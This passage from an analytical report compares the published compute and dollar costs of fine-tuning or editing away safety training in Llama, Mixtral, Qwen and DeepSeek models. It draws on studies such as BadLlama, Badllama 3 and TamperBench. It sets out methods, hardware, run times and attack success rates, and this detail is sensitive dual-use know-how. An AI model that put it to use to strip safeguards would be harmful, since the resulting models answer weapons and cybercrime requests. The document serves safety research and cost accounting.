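The cost appendix also lists attacks from earlier papers on defences. Two used full fine-tuning, one taking 0.67 GPU-hours on an H100 and the other 1.08 on an A800, a version of the A100 made for export to China. Three used LoRA and took about 0.4 GPU-hours each on A100s. These figures are close to those Feng's team measured, although the list does not give the models' sizes.

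### How much cheaper than starting from a base model

An attacker could also avoid refusals by taking a base model, which has no safety training to remove, and only instruction-tuning it. Feng and colleagues estimate the cost of this approach from three published instruction-tuning runs: 500 H100-hours for Tulu 3 8B, 1,024 H100-hours for InfinityInstruct 7B and 2,560 A100-hours for Orca 13B. They conclude that the approach is about 270 to 1,400 times as expensive as their attacks.

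Both ends of that range come from dividing by 1.83 GPU-hours, the compute used by the most compute-intensive attack. The upper end compares Orca, a 13B model trained on A100s, with an 8B model attacked on H200s, which are about 3.2 times as fast at peak. Converting Orca's 2,560 A100-hours at that rate gives about 800 H200-hours, which lowers the ratio from 1,400 to about 440.

Comparing models of similar size is fairer. For 8B models, the ratio of 500 hours to 1.83 hours is about 270. For 7B models, the ratio of 1,024 hours to 1.50 or 1.67 hours is about 680 or 610, respectively. The H100 and H200 have the same peak speed, so these ratios don't have to be adjusted for the processor.

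The instruction-tuning runs also appear inefficient under the 6ND rule. Tulu would need about 32 GPU-hours, InfinityInstruct 44 and Orca 870, assuming 1,000 tokens per example and one pass through the data. Repeated passes, longer examples or idle processors could explain the much higher reported figures.

The ratios also depend on how good an assistant the attacker wants. The three published runs used between 940,000 and 5 million examples each, but the LIMA experiment produced a fairly capable chat model from 1,000. An attacker willing to accept a rougher model could train one from a base model in far fewer than 500 GPU-hours, so altering a finished chat model would save less compute.

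## Reported costs with LoRA and QLoRA, from 7B to 70B

Three papers report the dollar cost of removing safety training from Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reports doing this to Llama 2-Chat 13B for under $200. Lermen and colleagues also spent under $200 on models of up to 70B, and *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reports a cost of under $2.50 for Llama 3 70B. The table lists the papers' figures, including a run on Mistral's Mixtral model. HarmBench is a public test made up of harmful requests.

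| Model | Source | Method | Processor | Time | Price | What the price includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | Gade and colleagues | Full fine-tuning or 8-bit QLoRA (accounts conflict) | Not given | Tens of GPU-hours | Under $200 | GPU time at $1.50 an hour | AdvBench refusals: 99% to 2% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Lermen and colleagues | 8-bit QLoRA | One GPU | Not given | Under $200 | Data generation and GPU rental | RefusalBench refusals: 95% to 0.6% |
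| Mixtral | Lermen and colleagues | 4-bit QLoRA | One A100 | Tens of minutes | Within the same $200 | Data generation and GPU rental | Far fewer refusals; MMLU: 0.683 to 0.676 |
| Llama 3 8B | Volkov | QLoRA | One A100 | 5 minutes | Under $0.50 | GPU rental | HarmBench attack success: 11% to 93% |
| Llama 3 8B | Volkov | QLoRA | One T4 | 30 minutes | $0 | Free cloud service | No separate score |
| Llama 3 70B | Volkov | QLoRA | One A100 | 45 minutes | Under $2.50 | GPU rental | HarmBench attack success: 21% to 97% |

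These three measurements are not independent. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish wrote the 70B paper and, with a fourth co-author, *BadLlama*. Volkov works at Palisade Research, which those three belonged to when they wrote *BadLlama*, and he trained on the data from both earlier projects. The teams also kept their training data private, so outsiders cannot repeat the runs exactly. The compute formula and later work by other teams provide some independent checks.

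### BadLlama and the first $200

At $1.50 per GPU-hour, the rate Gade and colleagues use, $200 buys 133 GPU-hours. *unRLHF*, a blog post by Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023), gives a more precise price of about $160, which would be 107 GPU-hours at the same rate. Volkov, citing private communication, puts the training time at "tens of hours". These estimates differ but are of the same order of magnitude.

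The computation itself should have taken much less time. Volkov describes the training data as about 18,000 question-and-answer pairs. At 500 tokens per pair, one pass of full fine-tuning takes about 1.6 GPU-hours on an A100 at 40% utilisation, or 12.5 GPU-hours at 5%. The rest of the $160 must have paid for repeated passes, several attempts or idle processors. The project had the support of a research computing cluster, so the $160 may also be a dollar equivalent rather than an actual bill. However, according to the blog post, the same work is possible for under $200 on publicly available cloud hardware.

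The two papers contradict each other about the training method. *BadLlama* puts the training cost below $200 "even without any Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning techniques", a group that includes LoRA. Volkov gives the same price for the same run but describes it as 8-bit QLoRA. Full fine-tuning of a 13B model needs several data-centre GPUs, whereas QLoRA could run on one good consumer GPU because the frozen model takes only 13 gigabytes in 8-bit form.

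On the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, refusals fell from 99.03% to 2.11%. When the researchers let the altered model try each instruction three times, it refused none. They detected these refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they also hired three contractors to judge the answers to RefusalBench without knowing which model had written them. The altered model followed 99.5% of the instructions in most of RefusalBench's seven categories, with the exception of hate speech, where it followed 90%.

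According to the blog post, the model answered about 90% of RefusalBench requests helpfully, and a human rater judged the quality of its answers to be, on average, between "moderately helpful" and "very helpful". It scored slightly lower than the original model on most of eight general ability tests.

WizardLM-uncensored, a version of Llama 2 13B that other developers had trained to have no guardrails, was already available for free. It refused 13.26% of the AdvBench instructions and answered about 64% of the RefusalBench requests helpfully. For someone who would otherwise have downloaded that model, spending $160 raised the share of requests answered helpfully from about 64% to 90%.

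Gade and colleagues also report an earlier approach they abandoned, which was to train Alpaca 7B, a chat model built on the first Llama, to behave like a base model again. This cost about $50, but the results depended heavily on the training settings, and the model often repeated itself. The $160 for the final model apparently excludes such experiments, which took place over a summer research programme.

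### Llama 2-Chat 70B on a single GPU

Lermen and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.6% for their 70B model across the seven categories of harm it was trained on. They later added 103 requests involving copyright, a subject absent from the training data. With these included, the rate was 1.9%, so the model had largely stopped refusing even outside the subjects it was trained on. The researchers counted refusals both by having a human annotator read all 886 answers and by searching automatically for refusal phrases, and they reported the higher count.

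They also compared fine-tuning with a simple prompt change that requires no training. With it, the original Llama 2-Chat models refused only 35% to 55% of the AdvBench instructions, instead of nearly all of them, and the altered 7B and 70B models refused none. Someone who could already get about half the answers this way would therefore gain less from fine-tuning than the drop from 95% to 0.6% suggests, although the altered model needs no special prompt.

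The paper reports a single $200 budget for its work on three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, plus Mixtral. Taken literally, that covered four altered models and their training data, so the 70B model alone cost less than $200. Volkov counts about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs in the data set. At 500 tokens per pair, one pass with a 70B model takes 1.6 A100 GPU-hours by the LoRA rule, or 2.3 with recomputation, and costs about $9 at most, even at $4 an hour. Several passes with poor hardware utilization could multiply that by ten. Data generation, extra runs and unspent money probably account for much of the $200.

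### Llama 3 in minutes

Volkov applied QLoRA to Llama 3 8B and 70B, which Meta released in April 2024. Fine-tuning on one A100 took 5 minutes for the 8B model and 45 minutes for the 70B model. He reported costs of under $0.50 and under $2.50, which are rounded upper limits. If the A100 rented for $2 an hour, the two runs would cost about $0.17 and $1.50.

The two times fit the compute formula well. The 70B model has 8.75 times as many parameters as the 8B model, and its run took nine times as long. At 40% utilisation and without recomputation, both times correspond to about 1.2 million tokens of training text. That is 240 tokens for each of 5,000 question-and-answer pairs, about the same length as the examples in *Shadow Alignment*. Volkov also used the larger *BadLlama* data set and doesn't say which he used for the timed runs, but the figures are at least plausible.

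The abstract gives shorter times, one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B, apparently because it relies on two newer methods. One trains even fewer parameters than LoRA, and the other alters the model without training it. Volkov says these methods cut computing time by a factor of three to five. The drop from 5 minutes to one for the 8B model fits that claim, but the drop from 45 minutes to 30 for the 70B is only a factor of 1.5. For LoRA and QLoRA, the figures to compare with other work are 5 and 45 minutes.

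The 8B model also ran on Google's free cloud service, which provided a T4, an older data-centre GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory. That run took 30 minutes, six times as long as on the A100. This is roughly as expected, since the T4's peak speed is about a fifth of the A100's. The T4 has enough memory for a 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B, which needs only about 8 gigabytes during training, but not for a 70B model.

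One person can pay for the run and share the resulting LoRA matrices, which take up less than 100 megabytes. Volkov did the work as a four-week project for a course on AI alignment, and four weeks of a researcher's time would cost far more than $2.50.

### What the altered Llama 3 models answered

The table below gives the attack success rate on HarmBench for the original models and the QLoRA versions, by category.

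| Category | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 3.6% | 96.4% | 7.1% | 96.4% |
| Cybercrime | 17.9% | 86.6% | 38.8% | 100.0% |
| Harassment and bullying | 0.0% | 96.0% | 8.0% | 100.0% |
| Illegal activities | 3.1% | 95.4% | 6.2% | 96.9% |
| Misinformation | 23.1% | 96.9% | 40.0% | 93.8% |
| General harm | 13.6% | 86.4% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
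| Copyright | 27.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 32.0% |

Excluding copyright, the percentages imply 300 requests. Weighted by category size, the rate rose from 11% to 93% for the 8B model and from 21% to 97% for the 70B. Some categories are small. General harm has only 22 requests, so one answer changes its rate by 4.5 points, which is the difference between 86.4% and 90.9%.

Before any attack, the 70B model already answered 40% of the misinformation requests and 39% of the cybercrime requests, but only 7% of those about chemical and biological weapons. Fine-tuning therefore had fewer refusals to remove in the first two categories. One run removed the refusals in every category, so the price was the same for each.

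The attack success rate rose in every category except copyright. The copyright test counts an answer as a success only if the model reproduces the protected text, which it must have memorised. In the other categories, a classifier checks whether the model attempted the harmful task, and an attempt counts even if it fails, such as a program that does not run. Volkov points out that a model with a high attack success rate may even be writing gibberish. He planned to compare answer quality in a later version of the paper.

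The one clear loss in ability was on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, where accuracy fell from 75.95% to 67.64% for the 8B model and from 91.57% to 86.99% for the 70B. Volkov describes the overall decline as minimal, and the results of the other five tests support that description. The 8B model lost between 0.6 and 2.5 points on four of them and gained 4.5 on the fifth, a test of common-sense reasoning. The 70B model's score on MMLU rose by 2 points.

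Training a model to answer harmful requests probably did not improve its common sense. Volkov used shortened versions of the tests, which estimate the full score from a sample of questions, so changes of a few points in either direction may be chance. The 8-point fall in mathematics is less likely to be chance, and it fits the results of Yang and colleagues, who found that mathematics scores fell in seven of their eight models. Mathematics requires several correct steps in a row, which may make it more sensitive to careless training than a multiple-choice exam. An altered model may therefore have become worse at complicated tasks than one would expect from its MMLU score.

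### Mixtral and Mistral 7B

Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains several alternative sets of parameters and uses only some of them for each token. It has about 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion at a time. All 47 billion must be held in memory, but in 4-bit form they take up about 24 gigabytes, which fits easily on one A100. The amount of arithmetic depends on the parameters used for each token, so a training run needs about as much as one on a 13B model.

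Lermen and colleagues stored Mixtral in 4-bit precision and the Llama models in 8-bit. They tracked refusals throughout the run on an A100, which Volkov says lasted tens of minutes. The LoRA rule gives about 8 minutes for 1.2 million tokens, or 12 with recomputation. The model's MMLU score fell from 0.6834 to 0.6764 and its HellaSwag score from 0.8591 to 0.8525, both drops of less than one percentage point.

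Mistral 7B had far fewer refusals to remove. Volkov names it as an example of an open-weight model without safety fine-tuning. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) confirmed that its chat version readily answers harmful requests before any attack. It scored 0.64 on StrongREJECT, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly it complies. The most effective of their nine attacks raised the score to 0.90, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 for the other undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

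By the LoRA rule, a run of 1.2 million tokens on Mistral 7B would take about 4.5 minutes on an A100, roughly as long as Volkov's run on Llama 3 8B. But Mistral 7B has much weaker safety training to remove, so a low price for altering it mostly reflects its size and is little evidence of how well safety training holds up. Llama models are a better test because Meta put considerable effort into training them to refuse.

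Base models' scores also need careful interpretation, because a low score on a harm test can come from incompetence as well as from caution. Mistral's base model scored only 0.31, less than half the chat version's score, although it hadn't been trained to refuse. Hossain and colleagues read its answers and concluded that it was probably just poor at following instructions.

### Newer tests on Llama 3 and Qwen

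*TamperBench* also provides evidence from outside the group that produced the three price figures. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 training configurations for each combination of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result that lost no more than 10% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this limit, the most harmful fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3 8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Averaged over the 21 models, the StrongREJECT score was 0.81 after harmful LoRA training and 0.82 after harmful full fine-tuning, so LoRA reduced the memory an attacker needed with almost no loss of effectiveness.

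The researchers then tested two larger models with LoRA on just 64 harmful examples. Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3 32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3 8B. The larger models were at least as easy to alter as the smaller ones. They cost more to train, but their answers are also likely to be more capable, which makes the altered models more dangerous.

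Training a 70B model for one pass over 64 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 1.2 minutes on an A100. But Hossain and colleagues tried 30 configurations to find the best one. If each trial made ten passes, the training would total about 6 GPU-hours, or $12 at $2 an hour. Loading and testing 30 versions of the model would add to that and could easily take longer than the training. An attacker who accepts the first reasonable result can avoid most of this expense.

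However, LoRA does not necessarily reduce GPU-hours. Feng and colleagues note that earlier LoRA attacks used 2,000 to 2,500 parameter updates, while earlier full fine-tuning attacks used at most 250, and that the two types took comparable GPU-hours.

An efficient setup can greatly reduce the GPU-hours. In the more recent *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), training Qwen2.5 7B on 2,500 harmful examples took 62 seconds on four H200 GPUs, or about 4 GPU-minutes, which costs $0.28 at $4 per GPU-hour. This was probably full fine-tuning, the paper's main setting. Feng's team needed 1.5 GPU-hours for its supervised run on a model of the same type and size, also on H200s. That run appears to have processed about 8,000 examples, counting repeats, so it took roughly seven times as long per example if the faster run made a single pass. The faster run was used to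 build part of a defence, so its timing doesn't show how many refusals such a short run removes.

*TamperBench* also suggests that an attacker who wants only answers to harmful requests may be able to start from a base model without instruction-tuning it. Feng and colleagues estimated that such tuning costs hundreds of times as much as altering a chat model. Hossain and colleagues applied the same short attacks to base and chat models and got similar results. Averaged across the malicious attacks, Qwen3 4B's base version scored 0.84 and its chat version 0.76. In the Llama 3 family the chat versions scored higher, mainly because they wrote better answers, but the difference was very small at 3B and 8B. A base model altered this way may still be a poor general assistant, since the results come from StrongREJECT, which scores only answers to harmful requests.

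### Beyond 70B

The same approach works on much larger models. The research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Illusory Safety* (2025) that it removed DeepSeek-R1's safeguards by fine-tuning while preserving the quality of its responses. R1 was one of the most capable open-weight models available at the time. FAR.AI found the same weakness in closed models that customers can fine-tune, including GPT-4o.

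R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses about 37 billion for each token. By the LoRA rule, a run of 1.2 million tokens would take about 24 GPU-minutes on A100s at 40% utilisation, roughly half as long as Volkov's run on Llama 3 70B. R1 needs much more memory than Llama 3 70B, because its parameters take up about 336 gigabytes even in 4-bit form. That requires at least five 80-gigabyte GPUs, and in practice a server with eight.

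At $2 per GPU-hour, such a server costs $16 an hour. Spreading a mixture-of-experts model over several GPUs can leave them idle much of the time, but even if the run took ten times the estimated GPU time, it would finish in half an hour on eight GPUs. The rent would be under $20, not counting the time to download and load several hundred gigabytes of parameters. This is an estimate for LoRA with 4-bit storage, not FAR.AI's actual cost. A model of this size also takes more skill to set up than one that fits on a single GPU.

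## Why published costs differ, and what they leave out

Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned away the safety training in Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 in 2023, and Volkov did the same to Llama 3 70B for under $2.50 in 2024. The second figure is one-eightieth of the first, but the two cover different things. Both are also rounded upper limits, not exact costs, so the true ratio could be well above or below 80.

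### Taking apart $200 and $2.50

Published costs differ partly because of the training data. Lermen and colleagues' $200 budget covered generating it, but they don't say how much that took. Volkov reused data from the two earlier projects, so his cost nothing. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), which describes an early chat model from a Stanford University research centre, gives an idea of prices at the time. The team generated 52,000 examples with a commercial OpenAI model for under $500, or about one cent each. At that rate, the roughly 5,000 examples in Lermen's data set would have cost about $48, though the actual cost depends on the examples' length and the model used.

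The $200 may also have paid for more than one model. The paper gives it as the budget for three sizes of Llama 2-Chat plus Mixtral, while the authors' blog post, also titled *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training* (2023), gives the same figure for the 70B model alone. If all four models had the same training, the 70B model took about two-thirds of the computation, so the other three would explain at most a 1.5-fold difference in cost.

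GPU rental prices probably don't explain the difference. Volkov's 45-minute run was priced at $2.50, which allows for an hourly rate of up to $3.33. Lermen and colleagues don't give their rate, but the closely related *BadLlama* project used $1.50 an hour, and at that rate Volkov's run would have cost only $1.13.

The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference in cost either. Volkov had Lermen's 5,000 examples and the 18,000 from *BadLlama*, so he trained on at least as many as Lermen's team. The number of passes through the data could have differed, but neither paper reports it.

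Volkov used faster software, and he credits its more efficient way of computing attention with cutting training time by a factor of eight. That seems high for short training texts, because at 2,048 tokens attention makes up only about 3% of the arithmetic, although it can take a larger share of the time. The papers he cites for the technique date from 2022 and 2023, so Lermen's team may have used it too. Lermen's team stored the 70B model in 8-bit form, which nearly fills an 80-gigabyte GPU and leaves little room to process several examples at once. Without a run time for their 70B model, no one can work out how much either difference mattered.

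| Item | In the $200 | In the $2.50 | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating data | Yes | No, reused | Perhaps $48 |
| Number of models | Four, or one | One | A factor of up to 1.5 |
| GPU rate | Not given | Up to $3.33 an hour | Probably none |
| Training examples | About 5,000 | About 5,000 or 18,000 | None |
| Software and storage | 8-bit | Faster software, 4-bit | Unknown |
| Discarded runs | Not stated | Apparently excluded | Unknown |

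The items that have estimates explain little of the difference. Suppose Lermen's team spent the whole $200, with $48 going to data and about two-thirds of the remainder to the 70B model. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, the 70B model's share of about $103 would buy 69 GPU-hours, 92 times Volkov's 45 minutes. Discarded runs, repeated passes, idle hardware, slower software or unspent money must account for the rest of the difference.

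A single efficient run in 2023 might have cost about $3.50, based on the 2.3 GPU-hours estimated earlier and a price of $1.50 an hour. If so, most of the 80-fold difference comes from what each sum covered, and the price of a training run fell by much less than that.

### The claimed fall from hundreds of hours to minutes

Volkov writes that better algorithms cut the GPU time needed to remove safety training from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024, but he timed only the 2024 runs himself.

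Volkov extrapolated the 2022 figure from Alpaca, which Stanford CRFM made by fine-tuning the 7B version of the first Llama for three hours on eight A100s, or 24 GPU-hours. Multiplying this by 65/7 gives an estimate of 223 GPU-hours for the 65B version. But Alpaca's training taught a base model to follow instructions, and that model had no safety training to remove. Stanford published Alpaca on 13 March 2023, so the estimate should be dated 2023.

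The 2023 figure is the privately communicated one for the *BadLlama* run on Llama 2-Chat 13B. Whether that run used QLoRA is disputed. Gade says it didn't, and a footnote in the blog post supports him, because the footnote lists a 13B model altered with LoRA separately from one altered without it.

The three points also concern progressively smaller models, with 65, 13 and 8 billion parameters. Volkov chose them to compare models with similar MMLU scores, citing the first Llama 65B and Llama 3 8B as examples. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a given level of ability costs someone who wants to misuse it. But the saving from using a smaller model comes from better pretraining, which Meta paid for, not from better ways of removing refusals.

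Compute fell by a factor of about 2,700, from 223 GPU-hours to 5 minutes. The smaller model accounts for a factor of 8. Alpaca had about ten times as many examples as the smaller of Volkov's data sets, and full fine-tuning takes 1.5 times as much arithmetic as LoRA. Together these differences account for a factor of about 125. That leaves a factor of roughly 20 for faster software, fewer passes, shorter examples and better use of the hardware, only some of which is algorithmic progress.

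The fall in GPU time looks much smaller if we compare only projects that actually removed safety training. Yang and colleagues needed at most one GPU-hour for a 7B model in 2023, and perhaps only a few minutes. Volkov's 5 minutes for an 8B model is therefore at most about 12 times faster, and may be no faster. The fall from tens of hours to minutes appears only if *BadLlama* is used to represent 2023.

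Volkov's course project summary describes the improvement as "tens of GPU-hours and $200 to 30min and $0". The cost was $0 only because Google paid for the GPU. Free access is useful to someone with no money to spend, but the $0 figure isn't a measure of technical progress.

Volkov also concluded that a further 2- to 10-fold reduction should be possible in 2025. For the 8B model, that would mean 30 seconds to 2.5 minutes on an A100. The timed runs from 2026 described earlier took longer. Feng and colleagues needed at least one GPU-hour per model on H200s. The run that altered Qwen2.5 7B in 62 seconds used four H200s, which is equivalent to about 13 minutes on one A100, based on peak speed. Neither team was trying to find the lowest price, so these results don't disprove the forecast.

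Training on fewer examples could have produced the saving. Hossain and colleagues altered Llama 3 70B with 64 examples. By the LoRA rule, ten passes through 64 examples of 500 tokens would take about 12 minutes on an A100, compared with Volkov's 45. This estimate, which hasn't been checked against a measured time, is within the predicted range. Using fewer examples also doesn't depend on any advance made in 2025, since Yang's team was already using 100 examples in 2023. When runs are this short, reducing the computation further hardly changes the cost.

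### From run cost to project cost

Volkov's $2.50 is a run cost. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules that help estimate a project cost. The rules are meant for laws that apply to AI developers whose spending or compute exceeds a threshold, but they also work for much smaller projects.

Their main rule is to count all technical spending that leads to the finished system, including data preparation, testing and discarded runs. They cite DeepSeek-V3's widely quoted $6 million budget as an example of narrow accounting, because it leaves out the compute spent on DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model whose outputs helped train V3.

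Another rule exempts resources that anyone can obtain for free, so someone who alters Llama 3 doesn't have to count what Meta spent on training it. Volkov's two data sets were private, so this exemption doesn't apply to them. The rules also count what a developer gains through partnerships, and Volkov worked at the organisation behind much of the earlier research. These rules give good reason to add at least part of the original data cost to his $2.50.

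Casper, Bailey and Schreier also want developers to list each activity separately, with its cost and the reasons for any estimate or exemption. Such a list would have settled most of the questions about the $200. Their definition of development leaves out human labour, which can be the largest cost of a small fine-tuning project, so the example below adds it as a separate item.

The example is for someone who fine-tunes Llama 3 70B with no existing data and rents an A100 at $2 an hour. The successful run takes as long as Volkov's, and the data cost uses Alpaca's rate. The number of failed runs, the testing time and the engineer's hourly rate are assumptions.

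| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Successful run | 0.75 GPU-hours | $1.50 |
| Ten failed runs | 7.5 GPU-hours | $15.00 |
| Testing eleven versions | 11 GPU-hours | $22.00 |
| Data | 5,000 examples | $48.00 |
| Engineer | 10 hours at $60 | $600.00 |
| Total | | $686.50 |

The total is about 460 times the cost of the successful run. The engineer's ten hours make up 87% of the total and cost about 16 times as much as all the GPU time. Even at $9 an hour, the engineer's time would cost more than the GPU time and data combined. Halving the GPU rental price would save only $19, less than the cost of 20 minutes of the engineer's time.

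The published projects took far more than ten hours. A four-week project like Volkov's would cost $9,600 in labor at 40 hours a week and $60 an hour. The work Gade and colleagues describe took a summer. The post on the 70B model is vaguer, attributing most of the work to "just one engineer in a reasonable amount of time". Someone who copies a known method can skip much of this work.

Careful testing can also cost more than training. Gade and colleagues hired three people to judge the answers of three models to 783 requests each. If each person spent one minute per answer, the judging would take about 117 hours and cost more than the $200 training budget at any wage above $1.71 an hour. An attacker doesn't need to test so thoroughly and could try a few questions instead.

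### What the success rates miss

A model can stop refusing without becoming helpful. Gade and colleagues found that models sometimes follow a slightly different instruction from the one in the request. Gade and colleagues call this a deflection, and a count of refusals misses it. Deciding what counts as a refusal also takes some judgement, and their three raters disagreed in 3% of cases.

Many papers detect refusals by searching for stock phrases. This costs little, but it misses refusals in unusual words and can count an answer as a refusal because it mentions ethical guidelines. On the same 783 RefusalBench questions, the 2023 post reports 618 refusals (79%) by the original Llama 2-Chat 70B, while the revised paper reports 744 (95%). Both list the same eleven phrases for Llama, and neither explains the change. The human check added in the revised paper covered only the altered model, so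 it can't account for the difference. The altered model clearly stopped refusing almost entirely, with 3 refusals in the post and 5 in the paper, but the original model's refusal rate is uncertain by 16 percentage points.

Repetition in the test instructions also makes the results look more precise than they are. Lermen and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 instructions are slight variations on one request about explosives. Another 19 mention insider trading and 17 mention government databases. A model that answers one version of a request will probably answer the others, so these 60 instructions provide far fewer than 60 independent tests.

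RefusalBench, which the researchers wrote partly for this reason, has a similar weakness. They wrote some prompts by hand and had GPT-4 generate about ten similar ones from each, so the 783 questions come from only about 80 originals. The 0.6% refusal rate measured on it is therefore less certain than it would be with 783 independent questions. RefusalBench does cover more types of harm than AdvBench, including biological weapons, which AdvBench lacks.

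Comparing prices between papers is even harder because they measure attack success differently. Volkov counted eleven ways of measuring it in earlier work, eight of which used the researchers' own test questions. Some teams read the answers themselves, while others searched them for phrases or used an automatic judge. Two teams can therefore report the same 95% success rate for models that behave quite differently.

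### How useful the altered models are

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI measured more directly what remains after the refusals are gone. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on 51 harmful examples, then tested the models' knowledge, compliance and writing quality.

The knowledge test used multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers also scored the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, so they could measure its knowledge even if it would have refused. The Llama models' accuracy ranged from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion, and fine-tuning hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of a separate set of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%.

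The researchers combined the two results by multiplying accuracy by compliance. A model with 85% accuracy would score 0.04 at 5% compliance and 0.81 at 95%. They call the difference between a model's scores before and after the change its safety gap, and found that it grew with model size in both families. The original Llama models mostly scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so tests on the released versions barely showed how much more the larger ones could do once altered.

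The score is only a rough measure of danger. It uses harmless questions to estimate how well a model would answer dangerous ones, and the researchers acknowledge that the score would be too high if the model did worse on the dangerous ones. Other choices could make it too low. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), the team's summary of the work, warns that the small data sets may not fully reveal what an altered model can do.

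The writing test showed damage that the knowledge test had not. The researchers asked each Llama model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model rate the replies. The fine-tuned versions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, though the larger models lost less. Versions fine-tuned on harmless examples also got worse, so the harmful content was probably not the main cause. Many of the published prices rely on knowledge test scores, which can stay the same even when a model's answers get worse.

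Dombrowski and colleagues give no price or run time, but fine-tuning their largest model, which has 405B parameters, should take little compute. One pass through 51 examples of 500 tokens would take about 2.6 GPU-minutes on H100s at 40% utilisation, by the 6ND rule. Memory and labour were the greater obstacles. The team couldn't fine-tune this model with its standard software, even on eight H100s, and had to write a separate version of the software that stored the model at lower precision.

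### Removing refusals without training

Some methods remove refusals by editing a model's parameters directly, without training, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that one of them needed less computation than fine-tuning. The edited models also answered the trivia questions about as well as the originals, so the method did less damage than fine-tuning in this test. However, the team couldn't apply it to the low-precision 405B model.

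In Volkov's HarmBench tests, models edited without training answered about 94% of the harmful requests, excluding copyright ones, at both 8B and 70B, compared with 93% and 97% after QLoRA. On grade-school mathematics, the edited 8B model scored 71.4%, compared with 67.6% after QLoRA and 76.0% originally. The edited 70B model scored slightly higher than the original. The editing method's inventors supplied the edited models, so these scores don't show how well someone new to the method would do.

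Journalists who ran tests in May 2026 got similar results in minutes on ordinary hardware. Many users don't need to make the edit themselves. Volkov notes that a high-quality version of Llama 3 70B with its refusals removed was publicly available 20 days after the date he gives for the original's release.

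## How the cost compares with training the same models

Meta used 6.4 million GPU-hours to pretrain Llama 3 70B, and Volkov removed its refusals in 45 minutes. But almost any fine-tuning run uses far less compute than pretraining. The ratio is much smaller if removal is compared with the safety training itself, although developers disclose far less about what that training cost.

### What Meta reports about pretraining

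Touvron and colleagues list the GPU-hours Meta spent pretraining each Llama 2 model. Meta gives the GPU-hours for Llama 3 in its model card, a document published with the model, and those for all three sizes of Llama 3.1 in the card titled *Llama 3.1 8B*. The table's last column shows the utilisation these figures imply, calculated from the 6ND rule and each processor's peak speed.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | GPU-hours | Processor | Implied utilisation |
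|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 184,320 | A100 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 trillion | 368,640 | A100 | 38% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 1,720,320 | A100 | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | over 15 trillion | 1.3 million | H100 | 16% |
| Llama 3 70B | over 15 trillion | 6.4 million | H100 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 15 trillion | 1.46 million | H100 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 15 trillion | 7.0 million | H100 | 25% |
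| Llama 3.1 405B | about 15 trillion | 30.84 million | H100 | 33% |

The Llama 2 figures support the 40% utilisation assumed for A100s in the earlier estimates. The H100 percentages are probably a little low, because they are based on exactly 15 trillion tokens and leave out attention. NVIDIA's *llama3 dgxc benchmarking*, a guide to measuring training speed, gives 3.94 × 10^15 FLOP for one text with Llama 3 70B. If that text has 8,192 tokens, as in the guide's speed example, this is 15% higher than 6N per token, presumably because it includes attention. Using the higher count would raise Llama 3 70B's utilisation from 28% to about 32%.

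The Llama 3 hours cover pretraining only. The Llama 3.1 card lists "training time" without specifying whether it includes later stages. Llama 3.1 70B took 0.6 million more hours than Llama 3 70B, and some of those may have been used for instruction tuning and safety training. But Llama 3.1 also handles texts of up to 128,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 for Llama 3, so the difference can't be used to estimate how many hours safety training took.

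SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, took 39.3 million GPU-hours to train, which is probably far too high. That number appears in Meta's model card, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, but it equals the total for the three Llama 3.1 models. The card's table lists 7.0 million hours for Llama 3.3 itself, the same as for Llama 3.1 70B. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry, Meta has no page for a Llama 3.3 base model on Hugging Face, where it shares its models. Meta may therefore have given the Llama 3.1 base model new instruction and safety training and reused the earlier model's GPU-hours figure.

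The 6ND rule gives a rough estimate of the compute used to pretrain Mistral's models. At 40% utilisation, pretraining a 7B model takes about 93,000 A100-hours per trillion tokens. If Mistral 7B was pretrained on between 2 and 15 trillion tokens, the range for the Llama models, it took between 190,000 and 1.4 million A100-hours. Mixtral uses about 13 billion parameters per token, so it would need nearly twice as much compute for the same amount of text. These estimates are based on Meta's token counts, not on figures from Mistral.

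The reported hours cover only training runs. According to *Machine Learning Research*, an online publication, assessments of a model's environmental impact usually cover the final training run, although building an AI system involves much more. Experiments, failed runs and salaries would add to what Meta spent.

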